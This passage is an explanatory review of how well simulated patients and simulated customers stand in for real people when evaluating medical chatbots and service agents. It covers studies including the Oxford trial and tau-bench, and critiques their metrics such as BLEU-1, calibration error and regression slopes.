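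Other researchers have found that the patient model hardly matters. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to ask better medical questions, then tested it with six simulated patients. Four used different language models, one had a fact-checker to reduce made-up facts, and one had personality types from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. The personality types did not make the test harder. On American exam questions, the tested model scored between 55.6% and 59.1%, and it scored highest with the fact-checked patient. On Chinese questions, the scores stayed within 1.4 points of each other.

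Ding and colleagues call this performance remarkably stable, and it is stable enough to judge whether their training works at all. But changing the patient moved the score by up to 3.5 points, while the method beat its closest rival by one point in their main experiment on the American questions. A developer comparing two methods that close would need to test both with the same patient, and preferably with several. The comparison of patients used only one tested model, so it can't show whether a new patient would change a ranking.

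*KlinikeBench* did compare rankings on 50 tasks, and found that changing the patient model shifted the doctor models' scores but broadly preserved their order. Some of the shift may have been noise, because each change of patient required new conversations, which vary from run to run even with the same patient. According to Zhu and colleagues, *PULSE-CARE*, a 2026 audit by Srimonti Dutta and three co-authors, found that scores change substantially with the simulator, so a score holds only for the simulator that produced it.

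These findings are easier to reconcile if the patient's behavior matters more than the model that produces it. In *MedRoundsQA*, where accuracy stayed within two points, every patient model followed the same three rules: answer from the note, say "I don't know" when the note has no answer, and deny symptoms the note doesn't mention. Models that follow the same simple rules give similar answers, but a demanding role leaves more room for them to differ. GPT-5.1, for example, was given a hostile script and played a mildly reserved patient.

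A simulator may also favor a tested model from its own family. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models help people manage their emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users, and each gave its own model a higher score. Without those scores, the two simulators' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Their agreement with a ranking by human users was weaker, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

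## Comparing simulated patients with the words of real patients

The annotators in the antidepressant study could recognize which persona a simulated patient was playing, but checking whether real people talk that way requires a comparison with their actual words. One method is to give the simulator a real doctor's question and compare its reply with the real patient's. Another is to mix real and simulated conversations and ask people to tell them apart. Researchers can also compare many conversations of each kind to see whether features such as reply length and emotion vary in the same way.

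### Matching a real patient's answer

*Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers with those of real patients at a hospital clinic for digestive diseases in China. The researchers collected records and verbatim consultations from 150 outpatients, and annotators described each patient's personality, emotion, memory for medical history, understanding of medicine and fluency. The patient model received this description, the medical record, including the diagnosis, the conversation so far and the doctor's next question.

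The researchers scored its replies on five measures. The first, content alignment, is how closely a reply matches the reference answer in wording and meaning. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on the other four: consistency with the persona, factual consistency, naturalness, and relevance to the doctor's question.

BLEU-1, one of the formulas for content alignment, shows what matching can miss. If a reply has $c$ words, $m$ of which also occur in a reference answer of $r$ words, then

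$$\text{BLEU-1}=\frac{m}{c}\times\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

The second factor penalizes replies shorter than the reference. Suppose a real patient with Ms Brandt's complaint said her ankles had been swollen for "three weeks, give or take". The simulated reply "My ankles have been swollen for about three weeks" is correct but scores 0.22, because only two of its nine words match. The reply "Three days, give or take" is wrong but scores 0.80, because four of its five words match.

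Without the researchers' method, Qwen2.5-72B had the highest BLEU-1 score of the seven models, 0.20, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, 0.13. Yet the judge rated DeepSeek-V3 the most natural (3.96) and the most consistent with its personas (3.94). No model's average reached 4 on any of the judge's measures. Jiang and colleagues found most replies too formal and emotionally flat, and they attribute the low word overlap to the fragmented, colloquial way real patients speak. That explanation is plausible, but a real patient who answered the same question twice would also choose different words, and the paper doesn't estimate how well two such answers would match.

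Most of the reference answers probably didn't come from real patients. To balance the personas, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite existing cases with different personalities, and experts reviewed the results. This brought the total to 591 cases with 5,935 exchanges. If all 150 original cases are among them, Qwen2.5-72B wrote about three-quarters of the cases. It also scored highest on overlap, perhaps partly because the references resembled its own writing. Separate scores for the 150 real patients would avoid this problem.

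To improve the replies, the model first generates a medically accurate answer, then adds the persona's manner, and finally adjusts the detail and fluency to what the patient could remember and express. This three-stage method raised Qwen2.5-7B's persona consistency from 3.75 to 3.91, naturalness from 3.82 to 3.94 and BLEU-1 from 0.183 to 0.203. The gains for Qwen2.5-72B were smaller. Its naturalness, for example, rose from 3.91 to 3.97.

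Jiang and colleagues call the improvements substantial, but no rating rose by more than 0.16 points, and the judge belongs to the same model family as both patients. The first stage alone produced most of the small model's gain in BLEU-1, so the closer match seems to come more from content than manner. Running the stages in either of two other orders gave only about half the gain in persona consistency.

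Matching also can't show how the simulated patient responds when a tested model asks something the real doctor didn't, because every question comes from the original consultation. A simulator is most likely to invent an answer to such a question.

### Telling real conversations from simulated ones

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) drew on 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot. They found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas developers often test chatbots with simulated patients who are all cooperative and articulate. Most of the team works at Verily, a company with its own health assistant.

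Their own simulator models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. This should let a tester make Ms Brandt frightened or curt without changing her illness. Fifteen people judged whether conversations were real or simulated, with equal numbers of each, and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

How often people can tell a simulated patient from a human one depends heavily on the judges. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) showed 50 psychology students 20 dialogue excerpts. GPT-4o played the patient in half of them, and a person did in the other half. Half the students received a hint that computers tend to write more formally, avoid "um" and repeated words, and sometimes give longer answers. Students with the hint were right 68.3% of the time, compared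 with 55.0% for those without it.

Students without the hint judged most of the dialogues to be human, a strong bias that the 55.0% does not show. They therefore recognized 77.8% of the human dialogues but only 32.2% of the simulated ones. The human "patients" were junior doctors playing a part, so the students saw no dialogues with real patients.

### Why near-chance detection doesn't guarantee the same score

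If people can hardly tell simulated conversations from real ones, a tested model might seem bound to score the same with both. Something close to this would be true if the judges were perfect. For any group of conversations, such as those in which the patient mentions a cough, one can compare the share of real conversations that belong to it with the share of simulated ones. Let $d$ be the largest difference between these shares for any possible group, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Given equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, the best possible judge has an accuracy of

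$$A=\frac{1+d}{2}$$

Let $d$ be the largest possible difference, for any group of conversations, between its share of real conversations and its share of simulated ones. Conversations that end in a correct diagnosis are one such group, so the tested model's accuracy with real and simulated patients can differ by at most $d$. If the best possible judge, shown equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, identified only 55% correctly, $d$ would be 0.10, and the accuracy scores could differ by up to ten percentage points.

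However, fifteen people are probably not the best possible judge. In the students' experiment, a four-sentence hint raised accuracy to 68.3%, which implies a $d$ of at least 0.37 for those dialogues. With a difference that large, a score could differ by 37 points.

The guarantee also requires the judge to know the correct diagnosis. A false denial looks human to anyone without the patient's record, but it can lead the doctor model to the wrong diagnosis. The conversations must also be with the model being tested, because another model may ask different questions. Conversely, a patient who never says "um" may be easy to identify as simulated but no harder or easier to diagnose.

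In another experiment by Matos and colleagues, four language models judged how urgently patients needed care, using five patient personas and 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. The patient's communication style significantly altered the models' judgments. The score therefore depends on how common each style is among the simulated patients, and it can be wrong even when each patient is believable.

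Suppose a model judges urgency correctly for 90% of articulate patients and 70% of terse ones. If four-fifths of the simulated patients are articulate and the rest are terse, its accuracy is 86%. If only one-fifth of the real patients are articulate, its accuracy with them is 74%, even if every simulated conversation could pass for real.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing distributions can reveal such a mismatch. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* used 21 consultations from the same collection of role-played interviews as the students' experiment. Ten models received the doctors' lines and answered as the patient. The human role-players averaged 12.9 words per turn, close to GPT-4o's 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 13.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 words and Mixtral, an older open model, 89.7. Llama 3.3, which portrayed PatientSim's personas best, averaged 38.9, about three times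 the human figure.

All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the role-players and fewer interjections such as "um". Their replies were also closer in meaning to the doctor's question. This could matter for testing, because a patient who never strays from the subject doesn't test whether a doctor model can bring them back to it. No model was the most human-like on every measure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies were the closest in meaning to the human replies, but they were longer.

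A simulator can match the overall distribution of real patients' behaviour while giving each behaviour to the wrong patients. If frightened people gave short answers and calm people gave long ones, a simulator that made frightened patients talkative and calm patients terse could still produce the right mix of lengths. Measures of length, vocabulary and emotion also don't measure factual accuracy, so a simulated patient that invented every symptom could score well on them.

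### Patients who tell too much

Oversharing, called over-disclosure in earlier sections, is a difference in behavior that directly affects how hard a test is. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* identifies oversharing and a lack of variety as the most common problems in simulating patients with language models.

*Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It describes each simulated patient by six personality traits, which influence how the patient talks, cooperates and discloses information. The patient reveals medical facts gradually, as the doctor asks targeted questions or asks again. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *New AI framework simulates realistic patient personalities for LLM testing*, these patients were nearly as realistic as human actors and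 overshared significantly less than patients in earlier simulators. The summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how much the method helps.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as documenting unprompted oversharing. Its own simulator, PsyCPG, converts psychiatric records into patient profiles. Each profile includes a list of facts, each with one of four disclosure levels. The patient may volunteer a fact, mention it when the topic comes up, give it only in answer to a direct question, or withhold it at first because it is sensitive. For example, a woman with depression might volunteer that she sleeps badly, mention trouble with her boss when the conversation turns to work, admit to drinking only when asked, and initially hide thoughts of suicide.

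PsyCPG's patient model has the whole profile in its prompt, unlike the model that writes DIPSY's replies, so the levels work only if the model follows instructions. But the levels capture the fact that people find some relevant facts harder to talk about than others, which retrieval by topic doesn't.

To test PsyCPG, two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients based on 30 cases. GPT-5.6 Terra played each patient in two versions, one with a PsyCPG profile and one with only the raw case and an instruction to play the patient. The experts didn't know which version they were interviewing. They flagged excessive disclosure in 11 interviews with the raw-case patients and 3 with the PsyCPG patients, and artificial expression in 12 and 2, respectively. The average authenticity rating was 3.47 out of 5 for the raw-case patients and 4.50 for the PsyCPG patients.

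This is good evidence that PsyCPG improves on a simple prompt. It doesn't show how much the disclosure levels contributed, because the profiles also added personality traits, a life story and a social background. The experts had no transcripts of real patients for comparison, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't establish that the simulated patients are equivalent to real ones.

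Although the PsyCPG patients disclosed less, they were somewhat easier to diagnose. The experts' first diagnosis was right for 29 of them, compared with 24 of the raw-case patients. In all five cases where the results differed, only the PsyCPG patient was diagnosed correctly, a split that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers see this as a sign that the patients' behavior fits their disorders better. However, the model that writes each profile uses the diagnostic criteria to elaborate on the patient's experiences. This can introduce clues, as the researchers concede, so a more authentic patient could still make a test too easy.

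### The same interviewers with human volunteers

Mohammadi and colleagues tested two versions of an automated interviewer on simulated patients and on 101 adult volunteers in Iran. One version had only a prompt, while the other could also take private notes and consult diagnostic guidelines. Psychologists rated the interviews on a five-point scale for questioning, handling of risk, rapport and flow. The version with the extra tools scored 0.25 points higher with simulated patients (3.98 against 3.73) but only 0.08 points higher with the volunteers (3.83 against 3.75), where it scored slightly lower on diagnostic questioning.

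The simulated patients thus favored the same version as the volunteers, but by a larger margin. These differences are small, and each version interviewed different volunteers, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the simulator exaggerated the benefit.

The simulated patients differed more clearly from the volunteers in their diagnoses. Every simulated patient had a disorder, but the psychologists found too little support for any diagnosis in 58 of the 101 volunteers' transcripts. Two automated diagnosers read all the transcripts. One correctly withheld a diagnosis in 39 of those 58 cases and the other in only 27. They differed much less in how often they named the right disorder when there was one. A test with only ill patients can't measure how often a diagnoser correctly withholds a diagnosis, however realistic the patients sound.

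### Patients who never get confused

*Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models answered ten questions about each of four hospital notes from MIMIC-IV. The people came from a general online panel, and the researchers told them to imagine they were the patient. The models received personas that matched the participants' demographic groups.

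*AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion* (Yesil, 2026) compares how 99 participants and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions about medical notes. The models matched people better on factual questions than on questions about how they perceived the notes. All four chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" far less often than people did. The models reproduced the answers of highly educated participants well but had trouble with those of less educated participants, and they differed most from people on notes that were short but medically dense. Asking the models to reason step by step improved some factual answers but did not reproduce the range of human responses.

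The participants weren't patients reading about their own illness, so the study can't show how confused real patients are when they leave hospital. It is better evidence that a demographic label doesn't make a model misunderstand things the way people do. This matters for any test that scores how well a doctor model explains its advice. If the doctor model tells the simulated Ms Brandt to avoid anti-inflammatory drugs, she may agree at once, whereas a real patient might go home and take her ibuprofen, not knowing that it is an anti-inflammatory.

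## Simulated and real members of the public with the same medical chatbots: the Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested predictive validity directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave members of the public a medical scenario and a chatbot to consult, then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person. The person gives the diagnosis after talking to the chatbot, whereas in most of the tests described so far the tested model gives it. The score therefore also depends on what the person took from the conversation.

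### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that begin at home, such as a student's sudden severe headache or a new mother's exhaustion. They revised each one until they agreed on where the patient should seek care, with five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

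The 1,298 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the researchers matched each group to the makeup of the adult population. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. Participants chose where to seek care and named the conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions was correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. The researchers registered the design and analysis of this human experiment in advance, so they had little room to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

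When the chatbots received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on care and better on conditions, which it got right more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

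### What people left out

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The chatbots failed to suggest some conditions they had named when given the full scenario, and roughly half or more of the people who did receive a relevant suggestion left it out of their answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of scenario and chatbot. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was or how often it came.

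Two people given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both exchanges. One person added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent them to the emergency room. It told the other that this might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, so following that advice could have been fatal. The researchers present the pair as an example of chatbots answering similar messages inconsistently. The second person also left out the sudden onset, which is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed, but the symptoms they did report should have been enough for GPT-4o to recommend urgent care.

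Other people took several messages to give the relevant details. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve of the longest conversations. One participant opened with "I have a pain in my tummy" and described its severity and its link with big meals only after the chatbot asked a question. Another asked for urgent medical help, didn't mention a symptom until the third message, and later passed on a friend's theory that she had postnatal depression.

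People were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than random picks from the chatbots' suggestions. Two people seem to have trusted the chatbot because of its manner (one said it "seemed pretty confident"). Another withheld some symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them.

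### The same experiment with simulated participants

For the simulated version, GPT-4o played every participant. The researchers adapted their prompt from the one Johri and colleagues used. They gave GPT-4o the whole scenario and instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use short statements in everyday language, and not add symptoms. GPT-4o started the conversation, consulted one of the three chatbots, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. They added this experiment after registering their plan, to help explain the human results.

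| Who answered | Relevant condition | Right place for care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Human participant using a chatbot | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The simulated participants reproduced a little more than half of the drop in performance that occurred when real people used the chatbots to identify conditions. They reproduced none of the drop in choosing care, where they did about as well as the chatbots alone.

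One likely reason is that GPT-4o took the participant's place both in describing the symptoms and in making the final decision. Telling the model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge it has. When given the scenarios directly, GPT-4o chose the right care 64.7% of the time, more often than the other two chatbots, so as a simulated participant it could have received poor advice and still answered correctly. Asking it the two questions before it consulted a chatbot would show how much it relied on its own knowledge.

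### Ten repeats with one result

In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated participants either all chose the right care or all chose wrongly. Chance is unlikely to explain so much agreement, because even if each simulated participant independently had a 90% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$). The ten repeats evidently added little information beyond a single run.

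This is a serious fault in a safety test. The two people with the headache scenario received opposite advice from the same chatbot, and a developer would want to know how often that happens. A simulator that gives the same result every time would make the scenario look either almost always safe or almost always dangerous, when it is actually dangerous for only some people. Tests of realism that rate one conversation at a time would miss this lack of variation. The problem also appears outside medicine, where *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes simulated customers as too uniform.

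The lack of variation also limits how far the averages apply to other cases. The paper gives the 57.3% a margin of 5.6 points either way, which treats the 300 conversations as independent. For predicting results on new scenarios, the true sample size is closer to the 30 combinations, which would give a margin of about 18 points. Even that is too narrow, because the same ten scenarios appear three times.

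### What a slope of 0.33 means

An average that is too high would be tolerable if the simulation at least showed which scenarios people would find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues compared simulated and human scores for each of the ten scenarios and fitted a straight line for each chatbot. If $s$ is the simulated score on a scenario, $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the average simulated and human scores, and $b$ is the slope, the line forecasts a human score of

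$$\hat{h}=\bar{h}+b\,(s-\bar{s})$$

A slope of 1 means that human scores rise point for point with simulated ones, while a slope of 0 means that simulated scores do not help predict human ones. For choosing care, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 with GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 with Command R+.

Suppose that simulated participants average 57% and human ones 44%, roughly as in the trial, and that a new scenario gets 100% in simulation. With a slope of 0.33, the forecast for people is 44 + 0.33 × 43, or about 58%. For a scenario that gets 0% in simulation, it is 44 − 0.33 × 57, or about 25%. A 100-point difference in simulation therefore predicts a 33-point difference with people. If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, like others in the paper, this slope could be from 0.08 to 0.58, and the forecast for the easier scenario from 47% to 69%. Single scenarios also fall above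 or below the line, which widens the range. The interval for the slope reaches zero for Llama 3 and extends well below zero for Command R+.

Bean and colleagues conclude that the simulated scores only weakly predicted the human ones, but the shallow slope doesn't establish this by itself. Predictive strength depends on how closely the scenarios follow the line, which the correlation measures. If every scenario fell exactly on a line with a slope of 0.33, a developer could forecast the human scores perfectly from the simulated ones. The slopes and their intervals imply correlations of about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+, again assuming 95% intervals. With only ten scenarios, the true correlation for GPT-4o could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.9. The simulation may therefore have been a fair guide to which scenarios GPT-4o's users would get wrong, even though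 it poorly predicted how many users would do so.

Simulated scores were much worse at predicting human scores for identifying conditions. The slopes were −0.01 ± 0.34, −0.17 ± 0.29 and −0.01 ± 0.51, so the best forecast is close to the human average whatever the simulated score. Exam questions weren't a good substitute for human testing either. The researchers tested the chatbots on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while the human score was below 20%.

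All these regressions compare scenarios, but a developer usually wants to compare chatbots. The trial provides little evidence about that because it tested only three chatbots, and people chose care about equally well with all of them, so there was hardly any ranking to predict.

### What better retrieval could change

This simulator had no retrieval, and its prompt didn't describe a particular kind of person. With retrieval, a chatbot that asked too few questions would get less information and score lower. That might bring the simulated scores for identifying conditions closer to the human ones.

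A simulated patient built on retrieval uses the chatbot's question to search for facts, but in this trial the patient writes first. Many of the omissions occurred in that opening message, and Amelung and colleagues rarely saw the chatbots ask targeted questions afterwards. A simulated patient that revealed facts only when asked might therefore tell these chatbots even less than real people did.

The designer therefore also has to decide what the patient volunteers. The simulator in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), built to generate health conversations, sets how much a lay user discloses in the first message. It keeps the remaining facts in a private record and removes each one after the user reports having disclosed it. A tester could make about half of the opening messages incomplete, as in 16 of the 30 Oxford transcripts, and vary the missing facts from run to run. Some simulated headache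 patients would then leave out the sudden onset, which should make the results more varied. Thirty transcripts give only a rough guide, though, and nobody has tested this design against the trial's participants.

To misjudge the chatbot's advice the way people did, GPT-4o as the simulated patient would need a realistic model of how people choose among several suggestions. No retrieval system would produce these errors, because the patient's facts are no longer the problem at that stage.

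### Chatbots from 2024

The trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and better retrieval can't make those results current either. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by The Star said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. If so, newer chatbots may draw out much of the information people leave out, and scores for real and simulated users could rise by different amounts.

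Two more recent tests don't settle the matter, because neither had a person talk with the chatbot. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used written cases to test a product launched in January 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then partly repeated that test on other 2026 models and found that the exam-style format affected how often they seemed to fail.

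Repeating the trial with current chatbots would not be very expensive. The researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff, software and recruitment fees. Time is probably a bigger obstacle for a developer who changes a model every few weeks, because collecting the data took nearly eight weeks. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that chatbots should have to pass such tests with real users, as new medicines must pass clinical trials.

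### People playing patients

The human participants were also role-playing, using the same written scenarios as GPT-4o. This makes the comparison fair, but real patients might behave differently. Someone who really has gallstones knows where it hurts without having to find that detail in a text, and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be in too much pain to type a clear message. The human scores could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well real patients would do, and a better simulator can't resolve that uncertainty.

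Other researchers have studied people asking about their own health. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 participants preferred a chatbot that asked them for more context over the model it was based on. They rated qualities such as helpfulness and relevance, which don't show whether the advice was right. To measure that, researchers would need to know what was wrong with each person, for instance from a doctor's examination after the conversation.

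## Simulated and real customers on the same tasks: two tau-bench studies

Two research groups have made a comparison like the Oxford trial's in customer service, where software can check whether the customer got the right outcome. Both used the test tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). In it, one model plays the customer, and the model being tested is an agent that can write messages and use software tools to look up and change records.

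### How tau-bench works

The test has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has the shop's rules, which she can't see, and tools for finding orders and making returns or exchanges.

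After the conversation, software compares the shop's database with the correct final state. The agent passes if it returned the water bottle, changed nothing else in the database, and included the two amounts in its messages. Yao and colleagues ran the tasks repeatedly and rewrote unclear instructions until each task had a single correct outcome. The check is fast and consistent, but an agent can pass it while breaking a rule, for instance by processing the return before Ms Davis confirms it.

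The simulator's prompt contains all of the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, so the simulator doesn't retrieve anything. The two studies therefore test how well a language model plays a person without retrieval.

Simulated customers make mistakes even when the prompt contains every fact. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to the original test, reports that the simulator made errors in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline ones. The errors prevented the agent from completing the task in 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively. In a later version, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

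### Four countries and eighteen tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The researchers first ran all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly nine points is wider than the two-to-four-point shifts that some medical researchers found when they changed the model playing the patient. The newer models may also have seen the tasks in training.

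To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. There were nine groups of participants, eight with about 40 people each and one with 22. Six groups were American, with white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English each divided into three age bands. The other three were Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians aged 18 to 34. Each person completed four tasks.

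The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans, compared with 50% for the simulator on the same balanced set of tasks. The averages are close, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. To measure the errors themselves, the researchers used a calibration error. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level, then

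$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|$$

For the Americans, this was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On moderately difficult tasks, where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

The error on the hardest tasks may come partly from how the researchers chose them. If the agent's true success rate on a task were 30.8% with the simulator too, it would still fail five runs in a row 16% of the time ($0.692^5\approx 0.16$), and this could easily happen on a few of the 115 tasks. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, because success rates on repeated runs would tend to move toward the average for all the shop tasks, about 68%, not down to 39%. But each level has only three tasks, so the pattern may not hold for others.

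### Whom the simulator resembles least

The simulator's results were the same for every group, so the calibration errors differ only because the agent did better with some groups of people than with others.

| Group | Agent's success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
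| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among the younger groups, the simulator matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indians least well. The 11.2-point difference in success between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was nearly 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested the agent only with the simulator would get a single success rate and miss this gap.

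The order of the three countries is much less certain. A group of 40 people produced about 160 conversations, or 27 at each difficulty level. With so few conversations, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of four or five points by chance. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Giving the simulator a typical local name and home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, had mixed effects. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indians, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

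The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator to see who was at fault. In the conversations with people, the customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone caused 24.5%. In those with the simulator, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. Simulated failures therefore give a developer little idea of how the agent copes with a customer who misunderstands something or leaves something out.

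Like the Oxford participants, these people were playing a part, which probably caused some of their mistakes. In one task, the customer wants to split a payment between two cards and has three fallback plans if the shop refuses. A participant could easily forget one of these plans. The agent might therefore do better with real customers.

### The same 165 tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, published two months later, covers both the shop and the airline. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with three people for each of the 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

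They compared behavior in four areas: style of communication, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer asks for or expresses uncertainty about things, and how the customer reacts when something goes wrong. Software counted features such as polite words, very short messages and order numbers. If a feature has the value $M$ for a model and $H$ for people, the model's score is

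$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100, is the average of the four area scores and two others, one for agreement with people's ratings of the agent and one for the calibration error. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, at 76.0, while separate batches of people compared with one another averaged 92.7.

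In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish, giving details only when asked. GPT-4o answered every part of the question in full sentences, explaining that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. An agent tested with such customers rarely has to work out what a terse message means. Simulators can also say too much at the start. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

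GPT-4o also rarely objected when the agent got something wrong. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a booking for the wrong trip, and the human customer repeatedly said so, eventually writing just "Wrong reservation". When the agent told GPT-4o that its booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologized, said it wasn't sure of the right number, and asked for three bags on that booking anyway. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the patterns. Their counts of reactions to errors are only rough support, because the software searched every message for frustrated or accusing words, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

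The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable. The researchers describe these simulated customers as an "easy mode", and their excessive cooperation probably explains much of the gap. However, the agent did worse with all four models specially trained to imitate users or people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean a simulator is more realistic.

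Unlike real customers, the human participants were also screened. The researchers kept only conversations in which an LLM judge rated the participant's role-playing as good enough. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject confused or careless participants, the agent's true success rate with people is lower than 63.6%.

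### Do stronger models make better customers?

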